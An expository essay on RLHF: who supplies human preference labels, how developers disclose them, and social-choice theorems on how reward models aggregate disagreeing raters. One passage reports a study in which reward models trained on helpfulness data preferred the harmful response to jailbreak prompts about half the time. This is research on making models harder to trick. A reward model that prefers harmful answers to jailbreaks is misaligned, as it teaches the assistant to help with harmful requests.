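where $w_i$ is the share of all labels that came from rater $i$. If everyone does the same amount, this equals the number of raters. Now take the 143 workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, and suppose that 20 of them supplied 80% of the labels in equal parts while the other 123 shared the rest. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.032, so the effective number of raters is 31. Even if Anthropic had drawn all 143 at random from some population, an estimate of an evenly divided opinion would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, against 4 points if they had all worked equally.

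Of the 28 select workers who replied to the survey, 19 were white, one was Black and one was Hispanic, and 23 were aged between 25 and 44. Of the 115 general workers, 94 were white, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic. The 2020 US census counted nearly one person in five as Hispanic, so a largely American pool can still be far from representative of the country.

Bai and colleagues did not drop workers for disagreeing with them or with one another. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They also had a practical reason not to filter by agreement, which would have removed some of their most interesting contributors. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between two responses was harder.

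The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples. They agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor; random choices would agree 50% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One plausible reason is that individual workers' mistakes partly cancelled out when the model learned from all of them, so some of the 37% disagreement was probably carelessness and some was a real difference of view.

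The team said that it largely let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, but it also gave them a lot of guidance. Workers could read a page of sample responses with comments such as "great response" and "terrible response". On that page, the team also told them that the assistant should be polite, be humble about important questions and never pretend to have a son or a pet. Researchers discussed hard cases with the select group on Slack. The team also used the page to warn workers to treat any web link with great suspicion, but they still often preferred responses whose links led nowhere.

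| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional group |
| Location | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | The US for MTurk workers, who produced about 80% of the data |
| Main grounds for selection | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive material | Quality of the worker's own conversations |
| Agreement with researchers | About 75%, as a soft condition of hiring | About 63%, measured afterwards |
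| Replies to demographic survey | 19 | 143 |

In both projects, the raters were few, fairly young and well educated. The two groups differed most in nationality and in how much the developer required them to think like its researchers.

### What developers disclose now

Developers have since moved much of the recruitment to specialist companies. In the typical purchase Lambert describes, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. The developer uses the early weeks to adjust the instructions and expects to discard more of the early data because of its quality. When the developer rejects a batch, it is deciding whose judgements count, and outsiders cannot see that decision.

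The default contract often forbids the buyer to release what it makes with the data. There seem to be other obstacles to disclosure, because Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Meta disclosed that it gathered the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages, but the number of stages gives no information about the people who supplied the judgements.

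He writes that "professional workforces" now produce the data for the most popular language models, and that it is an open question who these people are and how their workplace influences them. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. An outsider could not fill in most of the table above for a current assistant.

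### Where people come in

Some of the newer feedback still consists of one person judging two answers. Developers want specialists for mathematics and programming, and have to book them weeks in advance. These specialists are human raters in the full sense, but a pool of mathematicians has no special claim to represent anyone's views on how an assistant should discuss religion.

Developers can also collect judgements from the people who use their products. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the user chooses between two responses, and presume that OpenAI will train a reward model on the choice. That is a reasonable guess, though Lambert notes that some applications use such choices only to compare models. He says image generators such as Midjourney do train on the pictures users select.

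Users know what they meant by a question better than any hired rater does. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the customer had wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors could get it wrong. But people like to hear that they are right, so users may favour answers that flatter them. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the unresolved question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce flattery, but raters would again have to guess what the prompt meant.

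AI feedback still depends on people, who write the judging model's instructions and whose preferences may have shaped that model during training. Many teams use AI feedback because they cannot afford raters, so their models may learn the preferences of earlier raters about whom the teams know nothing.

In other cases a program can produce the preferred and rejected answers. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the preferred answer and an incorrect one the rejected. Lambert gives the less obvious example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer gets one poem by giving a model the whole prompt, and another by leaving out the condition about the letter. The poem that meets the condition becomes the "preferred" answer, though nobody has compared the two. The human judgement came earlier, when someone decided that following such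 conditions was worth teaching.

| Feedback | Who or what judges each answer | What people decide | Is it "human feedback"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters, including specialists | A paid person | Each comparison, under instructions | Yes |
| Users' ratings | A user of the product | Each comparison or click | Yes, if the developer trains on it |
| AI feedback | A language model | The judge's instructions and some of its training data | Only indirectly |
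| Automatic checks | A program | Which tasks to set and what passes | No |

Developers may combine all four, so the phrase "human feedback" no longer reliably describes how a particular model learned. It still accurately describes part of the process, probably a larger part for questions of taste than for questions with answers a program can check.

### Written rules

Leading developers also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. They can train a model to follow these rules by including them in raters' instructions, by having a language model judge answers against them, or by other kinds of training. In each case, a small group of people decides once what raters would otherwise have decided in thousands of separate judgements.

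OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits on its models' behaviour, developers direct the models within those limits, and users direct them within the limits developers leave. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that the manner of a response should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, as shown by the user's own comments. If the policy works as described, individual users now decide some of the questions on which hired raters had the most influence.

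OpenAI, not users or raters, still decided what counted as style. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi objects that the cuts included passages headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the updated guidelines, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them do so.

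### Asking the public

Instead of leaving the rules to a few authors, a developer can ask a wider public what they should be. OpenAI began doing this in 2023 with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and that a committee of employees and outside experts gave ten of them $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. Many of the teams found that people's views changed often, so a model trained on a single consultation may not reflect what the public later thinks.

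Most of the teams asked participants for statements about how AI should behave, had them vote on one another's statements, and used mathematical methods to find the statements with wide support. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, trace this similarity to OpenAI's call for proposals, which required at least 500 participants and favoured methods that could work online at large scale. They identify six assumptions that most of the projects shared: participation must be scalable, it concerns a single general model, one procedure suits everybody, the result should be abstract principles, people should agree on those principles, and participants should be representative.

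The assumption about principles matters most for training. A principle such as "The wisdom of elders is important" might win support from both American parties but not help a model answer an ordinary request. One team, Case Law for AI, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between responses to particular situations, such as a guest who refuses to leave a flat, which is very similar to what raters do.

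A consultation whose agenda is fixed in advance can miss concerns that its organisers have not thought of. Moats and Ganguly illustrate this with a small focus group of teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object to quiz questions with Western references, but the teachers did not mind. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for schools across the country, students would learn to predict the questions. They recruited the group through personal contacts, so its views are not evidence of what Indian teachers in general think.

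Their most serious objection is that OpenAI kept the power to decide. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group ultimately decides on an outcome, but made clear that the results of these experiments would not bind it. Marci Harris of the civic technology group Pop Vox called such exercises "market research". Several teams also had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. This evidence comes from interviews and emails with members of six teams, most of whom were happy with the programme and said the company had not interfered. OpenAI had also been open that this was a pilot. It would therefore be unfair to say it misled participants, but calling the experiments "democratic" was still too generous by the company's own definition.

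*Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec, the company's rules for those models. OpenAI found that participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. It also published the dataset and demographic information about the participants.

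This was a much larger group than the InstructGPT contractors, but how well it represented the world's population depends on how OpenAI recruited the participants. OpenAI had written the document under discussion and could decide which objections to accept. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while the company kept the authority. The public's views also had to be written into the document before a model could be trained to follow them.

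Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three model constitutions, and that the US government buy only models that follow one of them. Developers could refuse to follow any of the three, but they would give up federal contracts. The council would choose from drafts by AI laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Members would serve for two years, after three months of instruction in AI. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials for that instruction, and they might influence the members much as researchers influence the raters they train.

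### From the raters to the model

Records of this kind can show who the raters were, how the developer chose them and what it told them, but it is much harder to establish how these affected the model's behaviour. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The explanation is plausible, but the contractors might have preferred cautious answers without any instruction. To find out, the team would have had to collect new labels under different instructions and train the model again.

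Comparing the two companies' models would not help either. Anthropic's raters were mostly American and OpenAI's mostly were not, if the survey is any guide. But the companies also started from different language models, used different prompts and gave their raters different instructions, and any of these could explain a difference in, say, how often the assistants apologised.

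## How the standard training objective combines people who disagree

Mathematical analysis can isolate the effect of the raters by holding everything else fixed, which is not possible when comparing finished models. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a developer fits a single set of scores to the choices of people who want different things, the scores rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. Developers may use it without knowing, because it follows from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's choices at once.

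The theorem concerns hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, lapses of attention, and the instructions the rater was following. In the main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly, but a poorer student may never find out how to afford college. Unless the conversation reveals a student's income, the reward model cannot learn that the grants matter to some students and not to others.

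### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a rater of type $z$ gives answer $a$ a value of $u(a,z)$ and always chooses the answer with the higher value. The reward model never receives $z$. All it can learn about two answers is $p(a,b)$, the share of the pool that prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count of an answer is its average share against every answer in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

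By convention, an answer is treated as beating itself half the time. This adds the same amount to every answer's count, so the examples below leave it out and add up the shares.

The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite, that the developer compares every pair equally often, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. The training loss may include a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, an answer that won every comparison would have no best score, because a higher one would always fit the data slightly better.

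The proof extends the balance of forces from the earlier case of 73 raters against 27. With only two answers, training stops when the predicted share matches the actual share. With more answers, each score takes part in several comparisons, and training stops when the errors on those comparisons cancel out. Leaving aside the penalty, this means that for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

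The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. Suppose $a$ has a higher actual total than $b$ but not a higher score. Then the scores predict that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any third answer, and wins at most half the time against $b$ itself. So the predicted total for $a$ is no higher than the one for $b$. This is a contradiction, because predicted totals equal actual totals. The answer with the higher actual total must therefore have the higher score. The penalty doesn't affect the argument, because it also grows with the score.

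The equation guarantees only that each answer's total is right, so the prediction for a particular pair can be wrong, even on the wrong side of 50%.

### When the majority's favourite loses

If 60% of raters rank three answers to a prompt A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A, the reward model scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to either alternative. The model ranks answers by the sum of their win rates against the others. A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. C wins 40% against A and none against B, for a total of 0.4.

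Solving the equation for this pool gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, and A a score about 1.24 higher than C's. The table compares the preferences these scores predict with the raters' actual preferences.

| Comparison | Share of the pool preferring the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

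Every prediction is off by about 18 points, and the errors cancel in each answer's total. No single scale can match all three results. Every rater prefers B to C, so B scores far above C. A must score fairly close to C because 40% of raters prefer C to A, so A ends up below B.

The composition of the pool can reverse this. If a share $p$ of raters belongs to the A-first group, A's total is $2p$ and B's is $2-p$, so A leads only when $p$ is above two-thirds. In a 70–30 pool, A gets 1.4 and B gets 1.3. Replacing one rater in ten could therefore turn a 60–40 pool into a 70–30 pool and change the winner, even though the majority favours A in both. The winner can also change by chance. If a developer drew 40 raters at random from a population split 60–40, about one pool in five would contain at least 27 people from the A-first group, enough to put A ahead.

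*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same split among five people choosing a favourite colour, and calls the result counterintuitive. But B has a reasonable claim to win, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of the pool ranks A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring such consensus options. It suggests, from theory rather than measurement, that this could partly explain why trained models feel like "the safe average", which people usually attribute to safety training. One weakness in this argument for B is that its lead depends on including C, which nobody ranked first.

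### The choice of answers to compare

Without C, A beats B with 60%. Adding more answers like C helps B, because each one gives B another unanimous win and A only another 60%. If raters treat $k$ answers like C, A leads only when its group's share exceeds $(k+1)/(k+2)$.

| Answers like C | Share of raters who must put A first for A to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 67% |
| 2 | More than 75% |
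| 8 | More than 90% |

A near-copy of A can help A instead. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse version of A, which all raters rank directly below A. A's total rises to 2.2, because it beats the copy every time, while B's rises to only 1.8. Voting theorists call this sensitivity to near-copies a clone effect.

The frequency of each comparison also affects the result, even if the developer adds or removes nothing. In the original 60–40 pool, A and B tie if the developer compares them with each other exactly twice as often as it compares either one with C, and A leads if the ratio is higher. In practice nobody sets these frequencies deliberately. The language model writes the answers that raters compare, so the kinds of answer it tends to write are compared most often. Two developers with identical raters could therefore get different winners because their starting models tended to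 write different kinds of answer.

The problem is worse when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then two-thirds of the pool prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that a cycle must exist whenever no answer beats all the others by majority. If the dataset covers all three pairs equally, the fitted scores are equal. But if it lacks comparisons between C and A, the scores put A first, and if it lacks those between A and B, they put B first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses a cycle to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

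The list of answers being compared also depends on which ones the reward model can tell apart. In the 60–40 pool, a reward model that could not tell B from C would have to score them equally, and A would then win with 60% against each. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and shrinks as the model's internal description of answers becomes more detailed. The other comes from disagreements that no single scale can express, and tends to grow with detail because the model then captures more of them. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more capable reward model may therefore represent people's disagreements more fully and still be unable to fit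 them.

### How strongly people feel

Each rater chooses an answer but doesn't indicate how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to averaging an answer's percentile in each rater's own ranking. A student who needs grant information to be able to attend college therefore has no more effect than one who finds it mildly boring.

One of their examples has almost the same shares as the 60–40 pool. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to each of the others, but B still wins the Borda count by 1.3 to 1.2. Here B, the compromise answer, can't be defended as doing the most good overall, because A's average value is more than twice as high.

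Processing the choices differently would not reliably fix this. Suppose A is worth nothing to anyone, while B is worth 3 to half the pool and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, it would be worse on average. The pool splits 50–50 in both cases, so the data are identical, and no fixed method that uses only choices can be right about both. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as ratings of how much each answer matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gave extra weight to strong feelings would cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

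Random disagreement can be harmless. If raters value answers alike except for random errors, such as careless clicks by people who basically agree, and those errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then the fitted scores rank answers by average value under fairly mild conditions. The problem described by the theorem arises when disagreement has a pattern, as it does between rich and poor students.

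Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the 60–40 pool, suppose that some A-first raters pretend to prefer C to B. This takes votes from B but not from A. If slightly more than a third of the A-first group did it, A would win. A hired rater who judges scattered pairs has little motive to misreport and little chance of knowing what would work. The risk is greater when the raters are users with a stake in the product's answers, such as people who organise to rate down answers about a political opponent.

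Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context using real text, where the missing information was the instructions given to raters. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness judgements, one on its harmlessness judgements and a third on both. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

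| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with people about which response was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a compromise between two questions that had been asked separately. In Anthropic's original data, the prompts revealed which question the worker was answering, so the reward model could score answers to each kind of prompt accordingly. To hide this context, the team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what a reward model does when the context is missing, but not how often it is missing in ordinary data. A reward model that estimated a spread of scores for each answer, instead of one number, did detect the mixture. The answers' features accounted for 53%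 of the variation in its scores on the combined data, compared with 77% and 89% on the separate sets.

### Overruling a unanimous pool

Borda count can overrule a majority but not a unanimous preference. If all raters prefer X to Y, anyone who prefers Y to some third answer also prefers X to it. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every other answer, and it also beats Y.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward model cannot produce every combination of scores. They tested the usual training losses against two conditions from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers X to Y, then X scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority preferences on all pairs form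 a single ranking, and requires the scores to follow that ranking if the reward model can produce it. The scores learned from the 60–40 pool already violate the second condition, since they do not follow the majority ranking of A over B over C.

In their setting, each answer has a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights. They prove that every rule of this kind that minimises a standard loss, including the logistic loss, can violate both conditions, even if every rater has ranked every answer.

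The proof hides a unanimous preference in a comparison too small to affect the loss noticeably. It starts with three answers, each described by two features: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). If 60% of raters rank A over B over C and 40% rank them in reverse, the logistic loss spaces the three scores evenly, about 0.27 apart. The first feature must then have a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of about zero.

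Suppose we then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of C is at (−0.01, 0.005), so it has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Both groups prefer it to C, the 40% because they dislike the first feature, and the 60% because they like both features but care much more about the second. But the fitted reward gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight near zero, so it scores the copy below C.

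Training does not correct the mistake because the two scores are so close that the loss on that pair is about 0.69 whichever one is higher. Changing the weights enough to reverse the order would worsen the predictions for pairs such as A and C, where the gap in scores is about two hundred times larger.

The published proof contains a minor error, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and say can be corrected. The proof gives the larger group a weight of 1 on each feature, which would make that group prefer C to its copy. In the example above, a weight of 3 on the second feature produces the rankings the proof needs.

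It is less clear how much this matters for real models. In the construction, the unanimous pool loses only a hundredth of a unit of one feature, so the theorem rules out a guarantee without showing that serious violations are common. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They defend the linear model by noting that a reward model's last step is a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network. The linear model is exact if the developer freezes the rest of the network, but developers usually train it too, which lets the features change to fit the raters. More flexibility may still not be enough, because Nasipuri and colleagues report a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree can fail both conditions. Nasipuri and colleagues also compared their own method with the standard loss on real data in which several people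 had judged the same items. Their method produced a linear reward with 16% fewer violations, so at least some of the standard loss's violations on that data were avoidable.

### The reply: one rater per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why the standard method works so well despite breaking such basic conditions. They argue that the failures depend on several people judging the same pair, which rarely happens. When one person judges each pair, the share of judges preferring a given answer is always 0 or 1. They prove that the fitted scores then satisfy both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer that beats every other by majority to come first.

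The Borda theorem explains why. Once every share is 0 or 1, the sum of an answer's shares is the number of rivals it beats. The Copeland rule ranks answers by this number, and whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, it produces that ranking. In particular, an answer that beats every rival gets the highest score.

The proof is sound, but the "majority" in it is the one person who labels each pair. Suppose a developer sends each of the three pairs to a different rater drawn at random from the 60–40 pool. B always beats C, and A has a 60% chance of winning each of its two comparisons. A wins both and comes first with probability 36%. B comes first whenever it beats A, which happens with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B but loses to C, so the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. The scores match the labels each time, but whether the labels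 match the pool's majority depends on which raters happen to be drawn.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose that a thousand similar prompts each get the same three kinds of answer, with one rater for each pair. Answers like A will beat answers like B about 600 times, and answers like B will always beat those like C. If the reward model treats similar prompts alike, as developers want it to, it fits those overall shares and puts B first again. The guarantee holds for a reward model that could score every prompt separately, but it supports much weaker conclusions about one that generalises. Nasipuri and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues place no restriction on the reward model, so Xiao and colleagues' proof doesn't refute the result for linear rewards either.

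Xiao and colleagues accept that their explanation depends on a budget constraint. They suggest that developers who collect several judgements per pair replace each set with its majority verdict before training. In the 60–40 pool, this gives A two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. Training on the shares from the same raters puts B first instead.

They also question whether a language model should have a single winning answer, since it can give different answers on different occasions. Under one condition they propose, group preference matching, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of the pool that ranks it first. For the 60–40 pool, it would give A 60% of the time, B 40%, and C, which nobody ranks first, never. Standard reward modelling does not achieve this. If a model gave answers in the proportions implied by the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, it would give B 51%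 of the time, A 38%, and C 11%.

### Which assumptions real data meet

The theorems disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different datasets.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Does real data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model has no information about the rater | Siththaranjan and colleagues | Yes, in standard training |
| The developer compares all pairs equally often | Siththaranjan and colleagues; Ge and colleagues | Sometimes for the answers to one prompt, but not across all possible answers |
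| Comparisons are unlimited | Siththaranjan and colleagues | No |
| Any answer can have any score | Siththaranjan and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues | Roughly, for a large network that the developer trains in full |
| The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features | Ge and colleagues | Only if the developer freezes the rest of the network |
| One person judges each pair | Xiao and colleagues | Often |

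InstructGPT fits the last row well, since OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Xiao and colleagues cite such practices and the cost of labelling to argue that this is normal, but they do not count how many datasets do it. InstructGPT also meets the condition of equal comparisons within each prompt, because one contractor's ranking supplied every pair for a prompt. That ranking decides the order only for its own prompt, so in the 60–40 pool, A would come first on about 60% of prompts and B on the rest, until the reward model generalised across them.

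Anthropic's workers usually compared just two responses at each point in a conversation. With only two answers, no third answer can affect the result, and Borda count, majority rule and the single label all give the same result. A third answer can have an effect only through generalisation, when the reward model learns how kinds of response compare across thousands of conversations. No theorem establishes exactly what it will learn from such patchy data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares the two fields and argues that the differences between their settings affect how classical social choice results apply to RLHF.

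To study disagreement, developers need datasets in which several people judge each pair, and these datasets break the one-rater assumption. Paying for more judgements per pair would bring training closer to the conditions of the Borda theorem, unless developers also changed how they combined those judgements.

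## Other ways of combining judgements and what each costs

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit of welfare, and the other 40% prefer Y by 5 units. Giving everyone Y instead of X raises average welfare by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 units. But if every rater always chooses the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the developer can't tell that the minority cares more.

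Less consistent raters give more away. If each rater chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, people with a gap of 1 choose their preferred answer 73% of the time, and people with a gap of 5 do so 99.3% of the time. The share choosing X is then

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.44$$

and Y wins. People who barely care often pick the other answer, while people who care a lot almost never do, so noise in the choices carries information about strength of preference.

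The labels contain less of this information when preferences are strong, because the logistic curve flattens. If the majority preferred X by 3 units, Y would still be better by 0.2 units on average, but people would choose X 57% of the time. They would also choose X 57% of the time if the majority preferred it by only 1 unit but answered carefully enough to choose it 95% of the time. The labels therefore cannot distinguish stronger preferences from more careful answers.

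Aiming for the highest average welfare also needs a justification. The best known is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that each person has consistent preferences over gambles. It also assumes that society's preferences are consistent and treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. But raters do not choose between gambles, and *The Sign Estimator* notes that its own utilities concern definite outcomes. The theorem gives a reason to add up people's welfare, but it doesn't show that choices between two answers measure it.

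### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far a method can fall short when it learns only from choices. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it.

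The model assumes that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that a rater who values A at $u(A)$ and B at $u(B)$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(A)-u(B)))$. Here $\eta$, the same for everyone, measures how closely choices follow preferences. The model also assumes that the raters are a random draw from the people whose welfare counts. It treats each prompt separately, so learning on one prompt has no effect on another. The main bounds describe what happens as the number of comparisons grows without limit.

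Some loss is unavoidable even then. Let $\eta$ be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average welfare is 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% choose it 38% of the time. Comparisons between the other answers also split 50–50. The data would look the same whichever answer the minority preferred, so no method can tell from the data which answer that is. If there are many answers, the one chosen will usually have an average welfare of 0.08 instead of 0.2, a distortion of 2.5.

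Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. If raters make several comparisons each, the limit still applies to any method that avoids favouring an answer which loses to every other by majority. RLHF has its own, higher ceiling if it is free to move as far from the starting model as it likes.

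| $\eta$ | Chance that a rater who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These figures depend on where the scale's zero is set. If everyone in the example gained 1 extra unit from every answer, the same loss of 0.12 units would give a ratio of 1.2 to 1.08, or only 1.11.

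One method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two models instead of giving each answer a single score. Each model gives an answer, and its score is the share of people who prefer that answer. The result is an equilibrium, a model that no other permitted model would beat on average. In the 60–40 pool from the previous section, where 60% rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A, the model would always give A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. In a three-way Condorcet cycle with equal groups, it would give each answer a third of the time.

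The equilibrium protects average welfare because the model wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted alternative, including the one that is best on average, which limits how much better that alternative can be. RLHF scores each answer by how it fares against the other answers in the data. Any argument about the welfare RLHF achieves therefore has to compare answers indirectly, through those other answers, and the error from converting win rates into welfare enters twice.

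| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$, at most of the order of $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

The exponential loss needs an unusual dataset. In one example, $\eta$ is 10 and all but one person in 5,000 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the remaining person values B at 1 and the others at 0. C beats A and B almost every time, but B wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with C, and A wins about 2.2. If nearly all of the data are comparisons with C, the reward model will score B above A.

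That would do no harm if the trained model could give C. But suppose the starting model almost never gives C, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. The realistic options are then A and B, and RLHF trains the model to give B. Average welfare is 0.0002, whereas A would have given 0.1, about 500 times as much. Gölz and colleagues show that if the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair together rather than independently, the loss can have no upper limit, even for a fixed $\eta$.

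### The reassessment of RLHF

In the last example, raters compare C constantly although the model almost never gives it. Gölz and colleagues noted that their proof relied on such a mismatch, and left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model.

In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues supplied an answer in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares one author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, where scores cannot go beyond a set limit. They measure the mismatch by $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the preference data and in the starting model. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$. With no mismatch it grows in proportion to $\eta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

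Both results can be true because Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over every combination of dataset, starting model and drift limit, whereas Oko and colleagues take it after fixing the size of the mismatch. Because $B$ is a logarithm, an answer ten times as common in the data as in the model adds only 2.3 to it, and one a thousand times as common adds 6.9. According to the paper's lay summary, the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

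How close a developer's data come to the favourable case depends on where the compared answers came from. A developer who asks raters to compare its own model's latest answers is close to it, but one who reuses a public dataset of other companies' answers may not be. Nash learning still has an advantage because it keeps its guarantee in both cases, but the 2025 result alone no longer justifies expecting RLHF to fail whenever people disagree.

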